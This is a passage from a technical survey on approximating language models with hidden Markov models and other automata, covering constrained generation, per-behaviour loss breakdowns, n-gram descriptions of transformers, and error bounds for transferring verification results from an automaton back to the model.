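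Yidou-Weng and colleagues did not find this advantage when they distilled GPT-2 Large. Their Monarch HMM with 16,384 states was not significantly better at predicting continuations than an ordinary HMM with 1,024 states, which needs a similar amount of computation. Differences in training may explain part of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues initialize a large Monarch model from the product of smaller trained ones, which they found improves large models significantly.

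### "Coach" and "employee"

The HMM's next-word predictions barely changed when "employee" replaced "coach" in the phrase "they fired the coach after just one". "Season" and "game" are likely next words for a coach, but neither makes much sense for an employee.

Three words follow the changed word, so it can affect the prediction only through the HMM's belief about its state, and such effects can fade quickly. In the two-state example, the belief in Sea is 0.65 after "boat" and 0.32 after "street". If the next three tokens were equally likely in both states, the two beliefs would move to 0.53 and 0.46. An HMM with thousands of states could keep the distinction by having separate states for sport and employment, but only if training favoured that distinction over everything else the states could record.

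### Letting the network supply the belief

The source model has already processed the context, and its internal vector contains much more information about it than the HMM's belief does. Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, called Learning to Look Ahead, in which the network supplies the belief and the HMM predicts what follows:

q(continuation | context) = Σ_z b(z | context) × q(continuation | z).

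Here z runs over the HMM's states. An ordinary HMM computes the belief b with the forward calculation. The simplest hybrid instead computes it by applying a single linear layer to GPT-2's last internal vector, which has 1,280 numbers. The training data were ten million 32-token texts generated by GPT-2, each split at a random point. Training adjusted the linear layer and the HMM together to predict the second part of each text from the first, and left GPT-2 unchanged.

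To choose the next token, the system needs a belief for every candidate. The hybrid runs GPT-2 once on the context and then applies one ordinary HMM update per candidate, because running GPT-2 on the context plus each of 50,257 candidates would be far too slow. All contexts share the same HMM, so the program can still reuse the backward table, which it would have to recompute at every step if the network produced a new HMM for each context. On a detoxification task, generation with the hybrid took 14% longer than with GPT-2 alone.

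The hybrid's perplexity on continuations was roughly 10 to 15% lower than the ordinary HMM's across the sizes tested, a reduction of 0.15 to 0.23 bits per token. For the next token alone, it was 60% lower, or 1.3 bits. A randomly chosen continuation has 16 tokens on average, so the first token accounts for roughly a third to a half of the total reduction in bits. In the "coach" example, the hybrid clearly shifted probability towards "season" and "game".

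Much of the ordinary HMM's loss at the next token therefore comes from a poor summary of the context. The hybrid has the same number of states, so those states can express much better next-token predictions than the forward calculation obtains from them, though part of the gain may come from the states themselves, because training changed them too. A better belief over states helps much less when predicting tokens further ahead. The remaining loss there must come from compressing the context into one distribution over a few thousand states and from the HMM's fixed transition probabilities.

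The hybrid is no longer a stand-alone automaton. The HMM still allows exact calculations about continuations, but only after the network has processed the context, so examining the HMM alone is not enough to search or verify the hybrid's behaviour over all contexts.

### Why a rough imitation can steer well

Guided text can remain fluent even if the HMM would write badly by itself, because the source model still supplies the probability of each next token. Only the ratios between the HMM's estimates for different candidate tokens matter, so if every estimate is ten times too low, rescaling removes the error.

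Even a rough estimate can be better than none. Many tools for structured output only mask tokens that would make the constraint impossible to meet. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending with "in the park", the masking tool Guidance attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, while Ctrl-G, which uses such an estimate, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

In CommonGen, a standard test of this ability, a model must write an ordinary sentence that uses three to five given keywords in any inflected form. BLEU-4 measures how closely the wording matches sentences that people wrote for the same keywords, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the methods below use GPT-2 Large. FUDGE uses a neural classifier to estimate the chance of success, and A*esque searches ahead for promising continuations.

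| Method | BLEU-4 | Sentences with all keywords |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 24.6 | 47.0% |
| A*esque | 28.2 | 98.8% |
| GeLaTo, 4,096 states | 29.0 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G, 32,768 states | 31.5 | 100% |
| Learning to Look Ahead | 32.1 | 100% |

The first two methods had an advantage because their versions of GPT-2 were trained on keywords paired with sentences. With a similarly trained GPT-2, GeLaTo scored 34.1. Ctrl-G also uses a different algorithm from GeLaTo, so the extra states may not account for all of its improvement.

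The hybrid's advantage over an ordinary HMM is smaller than it appears in the table. Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare its 32.1 with 29.0 for a "standard HMM", but all of that baseline's scores match those published for GeLaTo in 2023. In their own runs on the development set, the ordinary HMM scored 30.3 and two versions of the hybrid scored 31.1 and 32.0. With sentences limited to 20 tokens, the ordinary HMM scored 30.1 and the hybrids 30.3 and 29.7. Ctrl-G's ordinary HMM scored 32.1 on the development set. The difference is probably small because the hybrid's largest improvement is in next-token predictions, which the source model already supplies in guided generation.

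An HMM that imitates the language model more closely helps somewhat more. As GeLaTo's HMM improved during training, the sentences it guided got higher BLEU scores. Weng and colleagues compared HMMs trained on one million and ten million texts from Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt. At least one continuation was toxic for 23% of prompts without guidance, 3% with the HMM trained on one million texts and 2% with the HMM trained on ten million. They conclude that the quality of the HMM matters significantly, but the HMM trained on less text already achieved most of the reduction.

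### Correcting the HMM with the source model

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the source model to correct the HMM's errors. Its method, sequential Monte Carlo, generates several texts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, it compares each text's probability under the source model with its probability under the guided system. It then copies texts that the guidance made too rare and drops some that it made too common. As the number of particles grows, the output approaches the exact distribution of the source model's texts that meet the constraint. A poor HMM then mainly increases the computation needed.

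Dang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on a task that requires calling the right software function with the right arguments, in a strict format. The table shows the percentage of correct calls.

| Guidance | 2 particles | 16 particles |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| HMM, 1,024 states | 68.6 | 71.5 |
| HMM, 16,384 states | 69.2 | 71.6 |

Increasing the number of states sixteenfold improved accuracy by 0.6 points with two particles and by 0.1 points with sixteen. Generation was 10.2 times slower with the larger HMM than without guidance, and 3.1 times slower with the smaller one.

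On SQL database queries, guidance from an HMM with 1,024 states was less accurate than masking (56.2% against 59.8%) when there was only one particle and so no correction. With eight particles, accuracy was 69.1% with the HMM and 67.2% with masking. But a stricter mask, which also blocks tokens that leave too little room to finish the query within the length limit, reached 69.0% without an HMM. For this task, most of the benefit came from the exact calculation on the constraint automaton rather than from imitating the language model.

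### Constraints with many possible paths

Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton for the constraint, and this can be enormous. Suppose the tenth token from the end must be a keyword. Because the end of the text isn't known in advance, a deterministic automaton has to record which of the last ten tokens were keywords, which takes about 2¹⁰ states. A nondeterministic automaton can follow several paths at once and needs only about ten states. At each keyword, it starts a path that accepts the text only if exactly nine more tokens follow. For the SQL constraint, Dang and colleagues built a nondeterministic automaton with 31,858 states, but building the deterministic version ran out of memory.

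Multiplying an HMM by a nondeterministic automaton adds up paths, so a text with three accepting paths counts three times. Dang and colleagues accept this distortion because their particles correct for it. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, avoid it by counting only one designated path for each text. Calculating the exact chance of meeting the constraint this way would be #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their system, NFA-LM, instead estimates that chance from weighted samples of possible endings.

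Sun and Meel tested 500 difficult constraints, such as requiring a keyword to appear on both sides of a separator word. They used Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-4-E2B, each with an HMM of only 128 states. NFA-LM met all 500 constraints with both models. Ctrl-G met 226 and 217, failing mostly because large deterministic automata exceeded the time limit of 256 seconds or the available memory. GPT-5.6 Luna, given only written instructions, met 306. The masking tool XGrammar also met all 500, but GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as judge, gave its text average scores of 1.75 and 1.84 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.44 and 2.48 for NFA-LM. In one case, XGrammar filled most of a text with the word "end" before meeting the constraint near the length limit.

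NFA-LM runs in polynomial time and guarantees, for any chosen ε and δ, that its estimates at every step of a text are within a fraction ε of the HMM's exact values with probability at least 1 − δ. The distribution of whole texts is then within nε of exact HMM guidance in total variation distance, where n is the number of tokens. The experiments used ε = 0.1 and up to 64 tokens, so this bound is as high as 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 for 64 tokens would require an ε 64 times smaller and, since the running time grows with 1/ε², about 4,096 times as much computation. In the 232 cases for which Sun and Meel could also calculate the exact values for Gemma-4-E2B, the largest relative error was 0.3%, much smaller than the 10% the guarantee allows.

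All of these errors are measured relative to the HMM's probabilities. Suppose the chance of meeting a constraint after a certain token is 2% under the source model but 20% under the HMM. With ε = 0.1, any estimate between 18% and 22% satisfies the guarantee, though it is about ten times the source model's probability. Sun and Meel acknowledge that they have no bound on the difference between the two models' probabilities.

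Rejection sampling can measure the difference directly for constraints that the source model often meets without guidance. It generates unguided texts and keeps only those that meet the constraint, which gives exact samples from the distribution that guidance is meant to reproduce. Dang and colleagues used it as the reference for function calls. It becomes impractical when the source model rarely meets the constraint, which is also when users most need guidance.

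## Finding which behaviour was dropped

To find where an automaton goes wrong, a tester has to measure the loss at each position in a text and compare groups of positions. The average loss is not enough, because two automata can each lose half a bit per token when one is slightly off everywhere and the other matches the source model except where a name has to be repeated.

### Splitting the loss into groups

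The KL divergence is a sum over positions, so the losses of separate groups add up exactly to the total. A breakdown has four steps:

1. Sample texts from the source model, run the automaton on them and record the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at every position.
2. Label each position with the properties that are likely to matter: how far back the needed information lies, how common the context and the next token are, how long the text already is, how deeply its brackets or clauses are nested, and whether the next token is a copy of something in the prompt.
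3. For each group, multiply its share of the positions by its average loss. This gives the group's contribution to the total.
4. Repeat the measurement on human prompts, computer code or whatever else the automaton will have to handle.

Suppose 3% of the positions are copies, with an average loss of 6 bits, and the rest lose 0.4 bits each. The average loss over all positions is then 0.57 bits per token, and copying accounts for almost a third of it.

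A program can read most of the labels off the text, but two of them, distance and copying, require more runs of the source model. The tester finds the distance by deleting tokens from the start of the context until the source model's prediction changes. Repetition alone doesn't show that a token is a copy, because words like "the" recur in every text. The tester therefore replaces the token's earlier occurrence with a different word and checks whether the prediction changes to match.

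The loss for a group of next tokens can be negative, unlike the loss for a group of contexts. If the source gives "York" probability 0.8 and the automaton gives it 0.65, "York" contributes 0.24 bits and the other words together contribute −0.16 bits. The second figure is negative because the automaton gives the other words too much probability, not because it predicts them well.

The labels also overlap. Rare contexts may occur mainly in long texts, for example, so a high loss on rare contexts may be due to length. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, demonstrated the problem with networks trained on text from probabilistic automata. They split the KL divergence by state, token and transition, and examined how the loss on a transition depends on how often it occurs in the training text. The results differed depending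 on whether they let the frequency vary naturally from automaton to automaton or sampled texts that contained the transition an exact number of times. For one large set of random automata, the trend reversed. With natural language, a tester can get closer to a controlled experiment by changing one property at a time, for instance by placing the same name 5, 50 or 500 tokens before the point where it is needed.

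### How far back the needed information lies

For automata that remember a fixed number of tokens, the loss due to distance has an exact formula. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* defines the m-local entropy as the average uncertainty about a token given the m − 1 tokens before it:

H_m = −Σ_c p(c) Σ_y p(y|c) log p(y|c).

Here c runs over all sequences of m − 1 tokens, p(c) is the share of positions that follow c, and p(y|c) is the average probability of the next token y at those positions.

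An automaton with one state for each c has a fixed topology, so its loss is again a topology loss plus a fitting loss. With the best probabilities, its log-loss on the source's text is H_m. The source's own log-loss is its entropy rate h, the average uncertainty about the next token given the whole context. This gives

loss = (H_m − h) + Σ_c p(c) KL(c),

where KL(c) is the divergence between p(y|c) and the distribution q(y|c) that the automaton stores. The last term is zero if the two are equal. The best automaton that remembers m − 1 tokens therefore loses exactly H_m − h, provided that both averages cover the same positions. This gap is the information that earlier tokens still provide once the last m − 1 are known.

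The source model that repeats the token from two steps back has H₁ = 1 bit, H₂ = 1 bit and H₃ = h = 0.469 bits. The best automaton loses 0.531 bits with either no memory or a one-token memory, and nothing with a two-token memory. So even if H_m stops falling for a while, a longer memory may still help.

The gap depends on where the information is as well as how much there is. The same study rearranged the words in a corpus of news sentences, using one fixed permutation for each sentence length. These permutations are reversible, so the entropy of the whole sentence stays the same. But the 3-local entropy rose from 4.27 to 5.73, so the best trigram automaton would lose 1.46 more per word on the shuffled text.

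Counting becomes less reliable as m grows. For the original corpus, the study reports a 5-local entropy of 2.45, which is probably much too low, because the researchers fitted and scored the n-gram model on the same five million words. Most four-word sequences occur only once in a corpus of that size, so the next word looks certain. Even on artificial languages with 32 or 48 symbols, the estimates for m = 5 were off by 7.6% on average. With a neural source model, one can instead have the model predict each token of its own texts from only the previous m − 1 tokens. These predictions are one possible choice of q, so their log-loss is an upper bound on H_m.

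The formula also distinguishes automata whose memory is too short from those that make poor use of the tokens in memory. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (*What's in a Tree?*, 2026) gave a range of models exactly n − 1 tokens of context, for n up to 32, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. At each context length, language models of several designs converged to the same loss, which Das and colleagues take as an estimate of the n-local entropy. Their "tree-gram" model, which combines neighbouring tokens step by step in a tree, matched this loss up to about n = 8 but had a higher loss for larger n. N-gram counts and a spectral weighted automaton did far worse. A longer window would therefore not be enough to fix these automata, because they already waste much of the information in the window they have.

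No fixed window removes the gap completely on ordinary web text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the log-loss of OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B falls as the context grows. On web text it was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, while on poetry it nearly levelled off. About half of the fall in average entropy came from the models becoming almost certain about a growing share of the tokens. An automaton with a short memory would therefore be badly wrong on a small group of tokens, which should show up in a breakdown by distance.

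In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much preceding text Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B needed for individual predictions. They selected positions where the model's top choice was the actual next token and led the runner-up by at least 0.2. They then gave the model only the last 32 tokens and added earlier ones until it made the same confident choice. The last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of these predictions, even in government reports and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens.

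This is less encouraging for automata than it sounds, because a window of even 32 tokens has about 10^150 possible contents with a vocabulary of 50,000, and the selection leaves out every prediction that was difficult for the model. Vakilian and colleagues also looked for the shortest context that reproduces the model's whole next-token distribution, which is closer to what KL divergence measures. Under a strict criterion, a short context was enough for far fewer predictions, and many in the shorter documents needed nearly the full context.

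### How well n-gram rules describe transformers

Many language model predictions resemble simple counts from the training text. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories and a 1.4-billion-parameter one on Wikipedia, then compared their predictions with those of rules that use up to the last seven tokens. A rule keeps each of these tokens, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then finds every match in the training text and counts which tokens came next.

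For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows exactly those words. Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third allows any single token in place of "tired". For a passage ending in "Roxy loved to", the rule closest to the transformer was of this third kind. It matched a full stop, then any single token, then "loved to", and both the rule and the transformer ranked "play" first.

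There are 610 different rules of this kind. Nguyen gives 378, which seems to leave out most of those that use fewer than seven tokens. For each context, Nguyen compared each rule's prediction with the transformer's token by token and chose the rule whose largest difference was smallest. He then checked whether that rule and the transformer had the same top token.

| Rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
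|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule with back-off | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps only the most recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or replaces each token | 78.9% | 67.7% |

Only the top row describes a working automaton. It always uses the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. The other rows need the transformer's prediction to choose the rule, so they cannot predict what the transformer will do. This is why Nguyen calls the rules a description of the transformer rather than an explanation.

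Choosing afterwards is a large advantage. The choice among 610 rules can carry up to 9.3 bits of information, while the TinyStories transformer needs only about 1.6 bits on average to specify the next token itself. In the extreme case, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its own token with certainty, would reach 100% agreement. To rule out such a trivial match, Nguyen also measured total variation distance. With the best rule chosen by that measure, the average distance was 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for the fixed rule. The extra rules do bring the predictions closer, but a distance of 0.39 is still large. (Nguyen left out smoothed n-gram models, which might have narrowed the gap between the fixed rule and the best one.)

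The size of the transformer made little difference to its agreement with the best rule. Nguyen trained models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. Their agreement with the best rule, chosen by total variation distance, was 63.8%, 64.3% and 65.0%, respectively. The larger models were further from rules that use only one or two tokens, but slightly closer to the seven-token rules.

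The rules best described the predictions that stayed the same across training runs. Nguyen trained the TinyStories model five times on the same stories in different orders, then compared the five predictions for about 6,000 sequences of seven tokens. If a sequence was very common in the training text, the predictions generally matched each other and the counts for the full sequence. Many rare sequences also produced stable predictions, but these tended to match the counts for a shorter part of the sequence. Where the runs disagreed, no fixed rule could be close to all of them.

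A builder who has several training runs of the same network can compare them to predict where an automaton will fail. N-gram states are likely to fit badly in contexts where the runs disagree. But to reproduce one particular network, the automaton also has to copy that network's unstable predictions, even if they result only from the order of the training data.

### Predictions that depend on the prompt

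Nguyen's rules are based only on counts from the training data, so they cannot describe patterns that a model picks up from its prompt. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied these patterns in *In-Context Language Learning*. They generated random automata with 4 to 12 states and filled each prompt with 10 to 20 strings from a different one. The transformer had to continue the text in a language it had not seen in training.

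They then compared a 12-layer transformer's next-token predictions with those of simpler methods that learn from the prompt alone. The table shows average total variation distances, where smaller numbers mean closer predictions.

| Compared with | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| 3-gram counts and counts of shorter sequences, combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model of the prompt | 0.21 |
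| HMM fitted to the prompt | 0.31 |
| The automaton that generated the prompt | 0.36 |

A small automaton generated each prompt, but the transformer was closer to a 3-gram model than to that automaton or an HMM fitted to its output. A two-layer transformer was closest to a 2-gram model, at a distance of 0.20. The attention patterns also suggest n-gram prediction. In one 8-layer transformer, an attention head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens. It did not single out tokens that the automaton had produced in the same state. However, these transformers were trained on only 2,500 prompts, and more training might bring them closer to the true automata.

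These predictions resemble 3-gram counts, but a small automaton is not enough to reproduce them because the counts change with the prompt. Suppose a prompt consists of 100 three-symbol strings that together form a table of which of ten symbols follows each possible pair. There are 10^100 such tables, and a PDFA needs a separate state for each. This is the same obstacle as the bound on copying a list of words. If the prompt is fixed in advance, one can build a 3-gram automaton for it, but its distance of 0.21 would still be too large for many uses, and it would describe the model only after that prompt.

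### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Breaking down losses by kind of text reveals them only in the kinds that the tester includes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified parts of transformers and compared the simplified models with the originals on unfamiliar structures (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). One of their methods replaces internal vectors with the nearest cluster centre, as many automaton extraction methods do, although they didn't extract automata themselves.

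Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. When they reduced these vectors to four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Clustering the vectors caused a similar drop in agreement. The simplified vectors apparently kept coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that matter for unfamiliar patterns.

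Simplifying a model can also make it look better than it is. In another version, the second layer attended only to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues also trained character-level models on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and split the results by kind of character, as above. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often in the other languages than in Java. This gap was small for whitespace and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and words that had already occurred in the function. For one head, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and 61% in the other languages. This head appeared to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of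 the current token and copies what came next. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket.

A tester can check an automaton by building it from text that leaves out some structures, such as all sentences nested beyond a certain depth or all code in one language. If the loss rises sharply on those structures, the automaton fits familiar text but doesn't capture how the source model handles new cases.

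A test that checks only the next token can miss failures, even on familiar text. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column probability 1/7 does not track the board at all, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

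Vafa and colleagues test longer continuations, using tasks whose true automaton is known. Their compression test takes two contexts that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two contexts that lead to different states and looks for the shortest continuations that are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

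One study trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave the ride's origin and destination, then its turns, such as "north" or "east".

| Routes in the training data | Valid next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
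| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look nearly perfect by the usual test. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, it allowed the same continuations only 10% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing 10% of its turns with the valid turn it ranked lowest, only 6% of its routes remained valid.

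Large language models showed the same weakness on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so 53% of the time.

One can test an extracted automaton by treating the source model as the truth. The tester takes two contexts that the automaton puts in the same state, extends both with the same continuation and compares the source model's predictions after each token. A large difference means that merging the contexts lost information, even if their next-token predictions were the same at first, as with "my sister" and "my brother". The same comparison can be used on two contexts that the automaton keeps apart, to check whether the extra state is necessary.

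The taxi results also suggest that a simple automaton can be a poor copy of a transformer. The true automaton for Manhattan has about 21 million states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination. The transformers treat many routes differently even when they lead to the same state, so an exact copy of a transformer would need more states than the true automaton. Merging those routes would make the copy more accurate about Manhattan but less faithful to the transformer.

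### Kept, lost and untested behaviour

Automata usually keep the source model's preference for common words and common short sequences. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 training checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities for words. A finite-state machine can store word frequencies and n-gram probabilities directly.

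Even at 98%, the loss can be noticeable. If log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 4 bits, the unexplained 2% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of nearly 0.6 bits per word. The test items were words in single sentences, so they did not measure behaviour on long documents. Larger models moved further from the shorter n-grams during training. Similarly, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) found a small part of GPT-2 Large whose predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with bigram predictions, compared with only 0.583 for the full model.

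| Behaviour | Usually | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common words and short sequences | Kept | Nguyen's stable predictions; Michaelov and colleagues' regression |
| Whitespace and keywords in code | Kept | Small gaps in Friedman and colleagues' test of simplified attention heads |
| Names and lists repeated from the prompt | Lost | The copying bound; the large gap for repeated words in the same test |
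| Patterns learned from the prompt | Lost | Akyürek and colleagues' result, combined with the number of possible tables |
| New or deeper nesting | Lost | Friedman and colleagues' bracket models; growth in the number of states |
| Long strings | Lost under rank reduction | The one-state WFA that almost never produced long texts |
| Distinctions made several words earlier | Often lost | The HMM that barely distinguished "coach" from "employee" |

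The evidence that an automaton keeps some behaviours is weaker than it looks, because most of it shows only that a network resembles n-gram statistics, not that a particular automaton reproduces the network. The evidence on brackets and repeated words comes from small models and from simplifying one attention head at a time. Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying several components together might cause larger failures.

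None of these studies breaks down an automaton's loss by behaviours such as following instructions, refusing requests or reasoning over many steps, so these remain untested. Nguyen considers it clear that current models go well beyond n-gram rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. One could test these behaviours with pairs of prompts that differ in a single instruction, such as "answer in French" and "answer in German", followed by the same several hundred tokens. If the source model's predictions still differ between the two prompts at the end and the automaton's do not, the automaton has lost the instruction.

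## Carrying a conclusion from the automaton back to the model

A program can check every path through an automaton and prove, for example, that the automaton never writes a phone number. Whether we can conclude anything about the source model from this proof depends on how much the two distributions over texts differ, and on whether the question concerns typical or rare outputs.

### The event-probability rule

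Let P be the source model's distribution over whole texts and Q the automaton's. An event E is any set of texts, such as all those that contain a phone number. Its probability differs between the two machines by

P(E) − Q(E) = Σ_{x∈E} [P(x) − Q(x)].

This sum is largest when E contains exactly the texts that are more likely under P than under Q, and its value is then the total variation distance δ. It is smallest, at −δ, when E contains all the other texts, because both distributions sum to 1 and the differences cancel. For every event, therefore,

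|P(E) − Q(E)| ≤ δ.

Suppose δ is 0.02. If half of the automaton's texts contain no quotation mark, then between 48% and 52% of the source's texts contain none. If the automaton never writes a phone number, the source writes one in at most 2% of its texts. Chen and Kiefer (2014) recommend this shortcut for probabilistic automata in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*. When the distance between two machines is small, checking one may give good bounds for the other.

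The rule covers the worst possible event, so some conclusions can still hold when δ is large. For sequences of a hundred tokens, the coin-toss automaton is at a distance of more than 0.9999 from its source, yet it exactly reproduces the frequency of every pair of neighbouring tokens. But δ alone is not enough to tell which conclusions are safe.

### How the error grows with length

Testers usually compare next-token distributions. Let ε be the total variation distance between the model's and the automaton's next-token distributions, averaged over all positions in n-token texts from the source. The total variation distance between their distributions over whole texts is then at most nε.

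The bound follows from replacing the automaton with the source one token at a time. At first, the automaton generates the whole text. Next, the source generates the first token and the automaton the rest, then the source generates the first two, and so on until it generates all n. Each step changes which machine generates one token, while the tokens before it still come from the source and those after it from the automaton. The step therefore shifts the distribution by at most the average distance at that position, and the n shifts add up to at most nε.

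With ε = 0.001 and 200 tokens, the limit is 0.2. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has a probability of 0.0001, which is 2,000 times smaller, so the automaton might never produce it. This can happen even when the average per-token distance is far below ε. If the automaton matches the source except that it never produces the token that begins the failure, that distance is only 0.0001/200, or 0.0000005.

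Errors can also build up almost as fast as the limit allows. If the source writes a forbidden token with probability 0.001 at every step and the automaton never writes it, 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of the source's 200-token texts contain the token.

By Pinsker's inequality, δ is also at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence over whole texts, in nats. For this bound to guarantee a δ of at most 0.01 over 200 tokens, the divergence must average less than about 0.0000014 bits per token. On news text, the best n-gram automaton that Suresh and colleagues fitted to their LSTM was 1.22 bits per word worse than the LSTM, nearly a million times that threshold.

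Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use the same inequality to show that, in the worst case, a small per-token divergence guarantees little about long outputs. They also measured the effect with human language as the original and a network as the approximation. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on human text, but the equivalent figure for its own long outputs was 61.2. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) covers models with up to 70 billion parameters and reports that errors still accumulate in models much larger than GPT-2. An automaton trained to predict a network's next token could drift from the network in the same way.

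Measuring ε on short texts and multiplying it by a larger n can underestimate the error. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compares the errors of two GPT-2 models on sentences of each length with the average per-token error multiplied by that length. On longer sentences, the actual errors exceeded this product. The limit nε holds only if ε comes from texts of length n.

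A small automaton usually cannot match its source, however its probabilities are set. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that in this case, ordinary next-token training produces a model whose outputs get worse as they get longer. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) report in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that part of this effect depends on how error is measured. Under KL divergence over whole texts, the trained model's error stays within a fixed multiple of the best achievable error, regardless of length. But the best achievable error is a sum over tokens, so it can still grow with length.

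### Rare outputs and chosen prompts

The distance δ describes texts the source generates without a prompt, whereas users choose their own prompts and attackers look for the worst ones. The whole difference between the two machines may be in texts that begin with one particular prompt. If the source generates that prompt with probability p, the two machines' probabilities for an event after it can differ by up to δ/p. Most prompts have a probability far below one in a million, but even at one in a million, δ = 0.001 gives a bound of 1,000, which is useless because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

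To cover every prompt, the per-token distance would have to be at most ε after every possible context, not just on average. The limit nε would then apply to the continuation of any prompt. Sampling cannot establish that the distance is this small after every context, because there are too many contexts. Exact calculation is difficult even when both machines are known automata. Chen and Kiefer prove that deciding whether the distance between them exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, although a program can approximate the distance to any precision.

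For most language models, the claim that a failure never happens is also false. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model can write any text unless the sampling program removes unlikely tokens. One can only claim that the failure's probability is below some limit.

### Model checking on extracted automata

*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) compares two ways of checking a requirement on a network that accepts or rejects strings. The first extracts an automaton from the network with a version of L*, then searches it for strings that break the requirement. The second uses the same algorithm to learn only the violations, which are the strings the network accepts but the requirement forbids, so it does not need an automaton for the network's whole behaviour.

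One network had learned which sequences of actions are valid for a car's cruise controller, and classified 99.91% of the test sequences correctly. The requirement was that the driver can brake only after accelerating, with no other braking in between. With a limit of 200 seconds per run, the first method produced seven automata in fifteen runs, and five of them broke the requirement. The network rejected every counterexample, and the researchers found no real violation among two million strings generated for each of the five automata, so the reported violations came from extraction errors. All seven automata had exceeded the size limit before matching the network closely enough. The second method reported no violations in any run and took less than a second.

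If the second method returns an automaton that accepts any strings, the network certainly breaks the requirement, because the algorithm can build such an automaton only after the network has accepted at least one forbidden string. But the automaton generalises from the strings the algorithm tried, so some of the other strings it accepts may not be real violations. The method was useful for a network that predicts the next message in a computer system's logs, much like a language model with 29 tokens. The network labels a log as normal if it gives the log a high enough probability. In a test on 33,600 logs, it never labelled an abnormal log as normal. But the search found logs that it labelled normal even though they contained message types that never occur in the normal training logs. The resulting automaton indicated that this could happen when such a message was one of the first two in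 the log.

### What "probably approximately correct" covers

If the search finds no violations, Mayr and colleagues give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. After the algorithm proposes its i-th automaton, it compares the automaton with its target on m random strings, where

m = (1/α) × [i ln 2 + ln(1/β)].

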